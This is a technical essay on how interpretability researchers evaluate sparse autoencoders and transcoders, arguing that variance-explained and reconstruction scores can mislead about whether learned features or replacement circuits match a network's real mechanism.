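Interchange interventions test an existing hypothesis. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find one, because it breaks a network's activations into parts without anyone specifying them in advance. Researchers usually rank SAEs by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is R² applied to activations. A high FVE means the parts add up to something close to the original activation, but the network may not compute with those parts.

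### How an SAE works

One layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language network, produces activations of 2,304 numbers, but the network presumably distinguishes far more than 2,304 concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions can overlap because only a few concepts matter at a time. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form as

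h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The first line is the encoder. It turns the activation x into a much longer list of numbers h, one for each feature in the dictionary, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line is the decoder. Each feature has a direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, multiplied by their numbers in h, to produce the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

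‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ hⱼ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in the features, and λ sets the balance between the two. The objective does not measure the network's output or whether a person could understand the features. People or language models name the features afterwards by looking at the text that activates them.

Later designs control the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps only the k largest numbers in h. BatchTopK keeps the largest numbers across a batch of activations, so some activations get more features than others. JumpReLU sets a number to zero if it falls below a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries, from coarse to fine.

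The score is

FVE = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. Allowing more active features normally raises FVE, so researchers train several SAEs of each design and plot FVE against the average number of active features, known as L0. The design with the higher curve wins. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could in theory give every activation a feature of its own, which would produce a perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1 and teach nobody anything. Developers of SAEs knew that the score was a stand-in. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, states that better reconstruction and sparsity are not the ultimate objective.

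### A small coordinate that matters

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, a with variance 99 and b with variance 1, and later layers use only b. An SAE that keeps a and replaces b with its mean has an FVE of 0.99, but it removes all the information that later layers use from this activation. If the SAE instead keeps b and replaces a with its mean, the network's output doesn't change, even though the FVE is only 0.01.

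The scores also depend on the scale of a coordinate that has no effect on the network's behavior. If an engineer rewrote the network so that a was a tenth as large, the network would behave exactly as before, but the variance of a would be 0.99 and both SAEs would score about 0.50.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) reports a similar effect in a real network, GPT-2 Small, on the name task. One component carries information about both the correct name and the repeated one, and deleting the information about either name has a similar effect on the output. The correct name accounts for slightly more of the activation's length. Across a wide range of training settings, SAEs learned features for many individual correct names but few for repeated ones. When the researchers shrank the part of the activation that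 encoded the correct name, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated name. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. The difference in size was far smaller than 99 to 1, so even a modest imbalance can hide a concept that matters.

### Loss recovered and the choice of baseline

Another score measures what the reconstruction does to the network's output. A language network's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. The researcher replaces x with x̂, lets the later layers run, and calculates

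loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

Here H is the original loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss after ablating the activation. In the two-coordinate example, with mean ablation as the baseline, the SAE that keeps b recovers 100% of the loss and the one that keeps a recovers none, so loss recovered ranks the two SAEs correctly.

The percentage depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.2. If replacing the activation with zeros gives a loss of 13, the SAE recovers (13 − 3.2)/(13 − 3), or 98%. If replacing it with its average gives a loss of 5, the same SAE recovers (5 − 3.2)/(5 − 3), or 90%. SAEBench uses zeros, while Makelov and colleagues use averages. The increase of 0.2 is easier to interpret than either percentage, because it means the network typically gives the right next token about 18% less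 probability than before.

Some versions of FVE also use a baseline that inflates the score. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) notes that the "explained variance" it reports, following custom, does not subtract the average activation, so it is a share of squared length. If the average activation has a squared length of 9 and the variance around it is 1, always guessing the average scores 0 on the usual formula and 0.9 on this one. The paper also leaves out a few tokens whose activations are ten to a hundred times longer than any others, because an activation a hundred times longer adds ten thousand times as much to a sum of squares.

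Loss recovered has two further weaknesses. It is averaged over ordinary text, so rare behaviour barely affects it. If a concept matters for one token in 100,000 and losing it adds 5 to the loss on that token, the average loss rises by 0.00005. Loss recovered also depends only on the reconstruction x̂, so two SAEs that produce the same x̂ from completely different features get the same score, even though researchers want to interpret the features.

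### Recovering features that researchers planted

Nobody knows the true features of a real language network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore began with artificial activations. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features, neither of which is known for a real network.

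When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs had an FVE of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found close matches for 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs then had an FVE of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%.

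The recovered features were nearly all among the most common. With the frequencies used in this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for a little over half of the variance, so an SAE can score fairly well while missing nearly all the other features. A safety researcher may care most about these rarer features, since a network seldom represents something like sabotage.

TopK's success shows that an SAE can find the right features, and that we can't tell from FVE whether it has. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's advantage comes from the artificial set-up, because TopK did not stand out in their tests on real activations. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike real ones.

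### Partly random SAEs

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which they prevented part of the learning. If the usual scores measure how well an SAE has learned a network's features, these versions should do much worse. They built three:

- In the frozen decoder, every feature's direction is random and stays fixed. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
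- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each feature are random and stay fixed. The thresholds and the directions still learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and may move during training, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

Every SAE was trained on 500 million tokens, and those for Gemma 2 2B had a dictionary of 73,728 features. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

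| SAE | FVE | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing measures how accurately a probe can detect a concept, such as a profession, from the single most relevant feature. Guessing would score 0.5. The causal editing test, RAVEL, measures whether swapping features can change one fact about a city, for example, without changing others. To measure interpretability, one language model described each feature from examples, and another used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on this interpretability test, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

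A causal score thus did not distinguish the trained SAE from a partly random one, which scored slightly higher. This may be because RAVEL trains a mask to select which features to swap. With tens of thousands of features available, the mask can probably combine directions that mean little individually into an effective edit.

However, the result is weaker than it first appears, because no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. In the paper's summary, the trained SAE scores 0.72 on both probing and editing, compared with baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, but the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. The trained and partly random SAEs also had similar causal editing scores on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, but those ties are weak evidence because the trained SAEs themselves failed the test there, scoring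 only 0.51 to 0.53.

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting vector is 0.8 times that vector plus 0.6 times a perpendicular vector, which can be learned freely. Its similarity to a useful feature can therefore reach about 0.6, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the permitted directions have practically no chance of including any given feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough to edit a fact. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting vector to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3 to a useful feature, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68. With completely fixed directions it fell to 0.55, so learning the directions seems to help.

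FVE separated trained from partly random SAEs more reliably than the other scores did. Across two SAE designs, two networks and three layers in total, the trained SAE was significantly better on FVE in 30 of 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. This is partly because training minimises squared error, so leaving an SAE partly untrained is bound to increase that error. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure. This would serve the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's random labels did for probes.

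### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the network instead of the SAE. They used Pythia language networks with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Such a network cannot predict text, but SAEs trained on it often had similar FVE and interpretability scores to SAEs trained on the real network, especially for larger networks.

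As a control, they fed the trained network a new random vector each time a word appeared. Interpretability fell to about chance. The scores do respond to structure in the activations, but much of that structure comes from the text. Even a random network represents the same word consistently, so an SAE can learn features for individual words.

Heap and colleagues distinguished trained networks from random ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the network were building more abstract concepts. In random networks, they mostly continued to respond to one token or a few. An SAE may therefore describe a random network's activations correctly, but it would be a mistake to take its high scores as evidence that it had found something the network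 learned.

### Whether better reconstruction makes an SAE more useful

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity often didn't predict better results on other measures. With fewer than 100 active features, the Matryoshka design ranked fifth of the seven on reconstruction, but it did best on five of their benchmark's eight measures over roughly the usual range of sparsity. Increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 features to about 65,000 improved loss recovered for every design, but for most designs it made the features worse at separating concepts.

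Feature absorption helps explain the conflict. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate features for "pig" and "mammal" needs both to reconstruct an activation about a pig. A second SAE that adds the mammal direction to its pig feature can produce the same reconstruction with only that feature active. Ranking by FVE at a given L0 therefore favors the second SAE. But its mammal feature doesn't activate on pigs, so a researcher who deleted that feature to remove the concept of mammals would leave the concept in activations about pigs.

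Karvonen and colleagues call the reconstruction–sparsity curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. Their evidence for the Matryoshka design has since weakened. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six of SAEBench's measures and found that two of the five on which Matryoshka had led were unreliable. Both involve deleting the features most relevant to a concept and checking which probes stop working. When the test deleted 500 features, SAEs scored worse the longer they had trained. Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, advises researchers to stop using both measures.

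The remaining measures do not form a single scale of usefulness either. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 when Chanin compared very different SAEs, and 0.08 when the SAEs differed in only one setting.

### Comparing SAEs with features built from labels

Makelov and colleagues proposed judging SAEs by how close they come to features that a researcher builds from labels. For the name task, they labelled each sentence with the correct name, the repeated name and the order in which the names first appear. The feature for each label is the average activation over sentences with that label, minus the average over all sentences. A sentence's activation is approximately the overall average plus the features for its three labels.

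They used these features as a benchmark for three tests. The first checks whether the network can still do the task when it receives only the reconstruction, and whether it fails when it receives everything except the reconstruction. The second changes a limited number of features and checks whether the network's answer changes as it would if the researchers patched in the whole activation from another sentence. The third checks whether features have simple descriptions that fit their effects.

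With the labelled features, swapping one feature for another gave the same answer as the full patch more than 80% of the time. Edits using SAEs trained on sentences from the task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the correct name, but they required changing more features. Edits using SAEs trained on general web text often required changing 32 or more features to have a clear effect.

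This test also included a frozen-decoder baseline, two years before Korznikov and colleagues used one. The baseline did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the same sentences, so a causal test can distinguish learned directions from random ones. This one may have done so because it strictly limited how many features the researchers could change. The general SAEs, however, did no better than the baseline. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their SAEs extensively, and better ones might have done well.

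The method's main drawback is that it requires a task whose variables researchers already understand, but SAEs are most attractive for tasks whose variables nobody has labeled.

### SAEs that score alike but learn different features

If an SAE has found a network's real features, another SAE trained on the same network should find them too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, all for the same number of training steps. Loss recovered was only modestly lower with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and with 25 or 50 million it was very close.

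The features were much less similar. Ghosh and colleagues paired each feature in the SAE trained on less data with one in the SAE trained on 500 million tokens, choosing the pairs that gave the best overall match. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features matched closely after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% after training on 50 million. A researcher who relied on the reconstruction score would have stopped collecting data long before the features stabilized.

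More data may not be enough to make two SAEs learn the same features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features if they share an objective, their samples represent the same activations, training finds the best solution, and there is only one best set of features. The last condition is doubtful. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose had already found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. Some mismatch in the new experiments could therefore have occurred even with equal amounts of data.

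Later work suggests, more reassuringly, that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and tend to span the same small regions of activation space. Two SAEs may therefore describe the same region correctly using different sets of directions. That would be acceptable if the goal were to remove the whole region, but it would not support a claim that one particular direction is the network's concept of deception.

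### Choosing which features to change

Even with a good SAE, a researcher has to decide which features to change. Researchers usually look for features whose activity correlates with a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such correlations do not in general determine what an intervention will do.

Their proof resembles the problem of two models that fit equally well but have arrows pointing in opposite directions. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b, and b is 0 for every observed input. The observed data are then the same whether the output is a or a + 5b. But raising b by 1 leaves the output unchanged in the first case and raises it by 5 in the second. No score calculated from the observed activations and outputs can distinguish the two cases.

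Researchers who can run the network have another source of information. They can calculate the gradient ∇F, which gives the rate at which the output F would change with each number in the activation. For an intervention that adds an edit Δ to the activation h, the average effect is approximately

E[Δ(h) · ∇F(h)]

Guo and colleagues tested this estimate on four pairs of networks and SAEs by deleting one feature at a time. Among features whose deletion had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe was correct in only 17% to 35%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably in part because it often predicts no change. The probe uses only the last position in the prompt, and many features are active only at earlier positions.

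In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the feature that a statistical method had ranked first barely changed this probability, while deleting the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their results, so it only illustrates the general finding.

The gradient approximates the effect of small edits and can be wrong about large ones. But it takes little compute, so there is little reason to choose features for an intervention by correlation alone.

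### What FVE is good for

FVE requires no labels and no further runs of the network once the researcher has recorded the activations. It is also very stable. When Chanin compared SAEs that differed in a single setting, only 7 of 34 measures reliably told them apart, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. But a stable score can still measure the wrong thing, and Chanin notes that an arbitrary but repeatable calculation on the features could be just as stable.

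A low FVE shows that something is missing from the reconstruction, but not that the network needs it. An SAE that completely loses an independent coordinate with a share s of the variance cannot have an FVE above 1 − s. An FVE of 0.85 therefore rules out the complete loss of any such coordinate with more than 15% of the variance. In the two-coordinate example, the FVE would have to be above 0.99 to rule out the complete loss of b.

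Comparing SAEs can also be informative if they use the same number of active features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations with more realistic relationships among the features. The table gives their results with 20 active features.

| Design | FVE | Average similarity to the true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
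| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

FVE ranks the four designs correctly. With 100 active features it does so again, except that it swaps BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which are almost level on both measures. FVE is less reliable for comparing SAEs with different levels of sparsity. BatchTopK with 100 active features has an FVE of 0.89, about the same as TopK with 20, but its average similarity to the true features is 0.49, compared with 0.64 for TopK. These results cover only four designs on artificial data. They support using FVE to compare similar SAEs, but give no reason to treat an FVE of 0.90 as a sign that the features are right.

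### Explanations written in English

FVE is still the main score for some of the newest methods. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the SAE's dictionary with ordinary English. One copy of a language network, the verbaliser, writes a short description of an activation. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after a preliminary stage in which both copies learned from summaries of text, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning for three of Anthropic's Claude networks.

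Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without describing it truthfully. If the verbaliser wrote "Tuesday" for every activation about French cooking, the reconstructor could learn the code and FVE would not fall. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective does not require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. They rely on the preliminary training, and on a penalty for moving too far from it, to keep the text in normal English. This discourages obvious codes, but fluent sentences can still be false, as when a description of a passage about a royal dynasty names a king whom the passage never mentions.

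Squared error also ignores some differences between explanations. Suppose one description implies that a number is either −1 or +1 with equal probability, and another implies that it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with the same expected squared error. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) therefore reward the verbaliser for conveying the whole distribution of possible activations. In three families of networks, this preserved the gains in usefulness from ordinary training and limited the growth of false claims.

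Other researchers have kept reconstruction as the test but changed the baseline. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the activation, and compares it with the similarity to activations from unrelated text. If those two similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, the adjusted score is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. The paper also checks the individual claims in each description. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method loses little FVE on lightly retrained versions of a network. Because FVE measures reconstruction, this result doesn't show whether the descriptions remain true.

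Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a description by intervention as well as using FVE. When one of the Claude networks was about to finish a couplet, the description of its activation suggested that the network planned to end with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the network's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This result is evidence that the activation affects the choice of rhyme, which FVE could not have shown, but it covers only the part of the description that they edited.

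*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions contain information that a network does not give when asked. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. Across the paper's tasks, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text, for almost every wording of the question. The descriptions therefore reveal information that the activations encode. Like a probe, they do not show that Qwen uses a writer's native language when it continues an essay. Testing whether it does would require an intervention.

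## Replacement models that match a network's outputs by another mechanism

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains. To study how a network computes one activation from another, researchers use a related tool, the transcoder, which approximates part of the network's computation. A transcoder can match the network's outputs but compute them by a different mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admits to having underestimated how radical a change it was to move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders.

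### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Each layer of a language network has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's activation separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to imitate MLPs. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the MLP's input x and tries to reproduce the MLP's output. Training minimises the average of

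‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and zⱼ is the activity of feature j. The first term rewards matching the MLP's output, and the second rewards doing so with few active features. Neither depends on how the MLP gets from its input to its output, so the transcoder may take any route its features allow.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version that Anthropic uses, the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the activation at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of layer l's output is

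ŷₗ = W₁ₗ a₁ + W₂ₗ a₂ + … + Wₗₗ aₗ

where aₖ lists the feature activations at layer k and Wₖₗ holds the directions they write at layer l. Networks often amplify the same concept over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder can represent this with one feature, while per-layer transcoders need a chain of them.

Substituting the transcoder for every MLP gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language network, the largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Its replacement model chose the same next token as the network on only half of the test prompts, partly because errors compound from layer to layer. (The prompts were ones that the network got right with less than 80% confidence.)

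To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model. They add each reconstruction error back as a constant and freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The model's output on that prompt then exactly equals the network's. The added constants guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the model uses the same mechanism as the network.

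The steps of the local replacement model form an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. The strength of an arrow is the activation of the feature at its tail multiplied by a weight fixed for that prompt. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote naming a sport. Another runs from the player's name to features about basketball, and both make "basketball" more likely. Such a graph resembles one of Mohr's process theories because it explains a single outcome by the steps that led to it, though Ameisen and colleagues do not draw this comparison.

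### Olah's absolute-value example

Olah tested whether a transcoder finds the right route when the researcher already knows it. The network to be explained has one layer and replaces every number in its input with its absolute value:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each xᵢ was either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data recovered the two parts of the formula almost exactly. Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an additional feature, which contributes

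p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. It responds to p and produces p. The network treats p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network had not.

A smaller example shows why the sparsity penalty favours this. Suppose the network copies three numbers, each 0 or 1, and the training data contain only the all-zero input, inputs with a single 1, and (1, 1, 1). A faithful transcoder has one feature for each number. A memorising transcoder has a feature, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), that is active only on (1, 1, 1) and writes 1 to all three outputs. It also has a feature, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃), that writes 1 to the first output when only the first number is 1, and similar features for the other two numbers.

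| Input | Network's output | Memorising transcoder's output | Active features, faithful | Active features, memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The memorising transcoder reconstructs the training data perfectly with fewer active features, so training favours it. It fails only on inputs like (1, 1, 0), which the data never included. In Olah's experiment, too, the features for the first three numbers had shifted so that they no longer responded to p. How much the transcoder memorised depended on the product of the frequency of p and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

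Olah's proposed remedy is to penalise differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.01 in the input (1, 1, 1), only the first output of the network rises, but all three outputs of the memorising transcoder rise. Adding the penalty removed the memorised feature in Olah's example, although some of the other features remained slightly off.

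Matching the Jacobian has two weaknesses. A transcoder can do so without matching the network's mechanism, by adding barely active features with large weights, which change the Jacobian but add little to the sparsity penalty. In a real network, concepts also share neurons, and Olah expects part of the Jacobian to be a by-product of this sharing that a transcoder should not copy. Olah asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

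The Jacobian can also be used to test whether a replacement model matches the original's mechanism. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the MLPs they imitate, in the same 18-layer network. The similarity appeared to fall as the transcoders grew, although larger transcoders generally reconstruct better. FVE may therefore rise while the account of the mechanism gets worse.

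### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

Olah notes that a single-layer transcoder's mechanism can differ only so much from the network's, because the transcoder has to reproduce the network's activation after every step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after each operation would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained, because an early feature can supply a later layer's output directly.

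In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Georg Lange and colleagues tested this on a network that they had built by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

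The network first checks whether each pair differs and then whether both do.

A cross-layer transcoder can get the same results without the second step. For example, the first-layer feature ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other fifteen. When it is active, it writes 1 to e, 1 to g and, directly, 1 to i. Eleven similar features cover the other inputs in which at least one pair differs, and each writes the correct values for its input. The table compares this transcoder with one that has a feature for each of the five neurons.

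| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i | Active features, two steps | Active features, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other twelve inputs follow the same four patterns. Both transcoders reconstruct both layers perfectly, but the two-step one averages 1.25 active features and the shortcut averages 0.75. The shortcut needs a larger dictionary, but this does not increase the penalty, which applies only to active features.

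An intervention distinguishes the network from the shortcut. If we set e to 0 in the first row before the second layer runs, the network computes ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1), and i falls from 1 to 0. The shortcut computes i directly from the inputs, so i stays at 1.

The transcoder that Lange and colleagues trained learned a messier shortcut, with eight first-layer features that partly cancelled one another. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, and its second-layer features never activated. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the layers perfectly, but their second-layer features took e, f, g and h as inputs, as in the network.

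The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use does not simply count active features. It adds up

tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a)

over all features, where a is a feature's activation, c is a constant and ‖W‖ is the length of all the directions it writes, joined into a single vector. A feature that writes with equal strength to nine layers has a ‖W‖ only three times as large as one that writes to a single layer. Nine separate features would incur the penalty nine times. An early feature that does the work of several later ones is therefore cheap under this penalty too.

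Lange and colleagues suggest measuring the length separately for each layer and adding the results, or allowing features to write only to the next few layers. They had not tested either idea. One researcher tried the first on a Qwen 3 network and reported little change in how unevenly the active features were distributed across layers.

### Evidence from language networks

If cross-layer transcoders take shortcuts in real networks, early layers should have a disproportionate share of the active features. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the predicted token came from the first two layers,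 whereas the per-layer transcoders' contribution built up steadily with depth.

Results from a larger network are less extreme. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B that could distribute 360 active features freely among 36 layers. It used the most, about 14, in layer 16, which is hard to reconstruct. It used nearly as many in layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, and fewer than one in the last layer. Early features therefore seem to take over some of the later layers' work, but the transcoder still uses features in the middle layers.

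An uneven distribution also doesn't prove that a transcoder has skipped a step. The per-layer and cross-layer transcoder graphs disagree more clearly on the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph includes general features for present-tense verbs, which work together with features for "sell" and related words. Weakening the verb features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb features in the cross-layer graph, so that graph made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

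The two graphs would lead a researcher to expect different behaviour on a new licence. The intervention is good evidence that the verb features matter, so the cross-layer graph probably leaves something out. But nobody knows the true circuit, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the intermediate structure might be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a similar risk. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, while the cross-layer graph collapsed this chain into features at the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read because its paths are shorter, averaging 2.3 steps for one such prompt compared with 3.7 in the per-layer graph. But if the network does use the mutual reinforcement, the shorter graph is wrong about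 the mechanism.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question how much even per-layer transcoders reveal about mechanism. They compared transcoders with a simpler replacement that keeps only an MLP's most active neurons and applies a trained linear correction. The transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output better, but the simpler replacement came closer to the network's predicted probabilities. Someone choosing between the two by variance explained would therefore pick the one that reproduced the network's predictions less accurately.

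Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared Jacobians. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between a transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. Features that closely resembled a single neuron accounted for nearly all of it, and with only the remaining features the similarity was about 0.05. In two cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, though they call this finding preliminary. A feature may also represent a real combination of neurons without resembling any one of them, and a Jacobian describes only the effects of very small changes to the input.

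### Testing an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues first measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. These nodes have no incoming arrows, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. For one prompt, an obfuscated request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why the network refused.

Two scores summarise how much the graph depends on error nodes. Both use the absolute strengths of the arrows, rescaled so that those entering each node add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes.

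Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from feature F and 20% from an error, and F gets half its input from the prompt and half from another error. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score lies between 0.5 and 0.8.

On an example prompt for the 18-layer network, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Zhuo and colleagues used 100 prompts to compare four ways of training cross-layer transcoders. The table shows their figures for unexplained variance converted to FVE.

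| Training method | Active features | FVE | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 0.73 | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 0.72 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 0.71 | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.68 | 0.589 | 0.897 |

JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction but ranks second on both graph scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its having more active features, which give influence more paths that avoid the errors.

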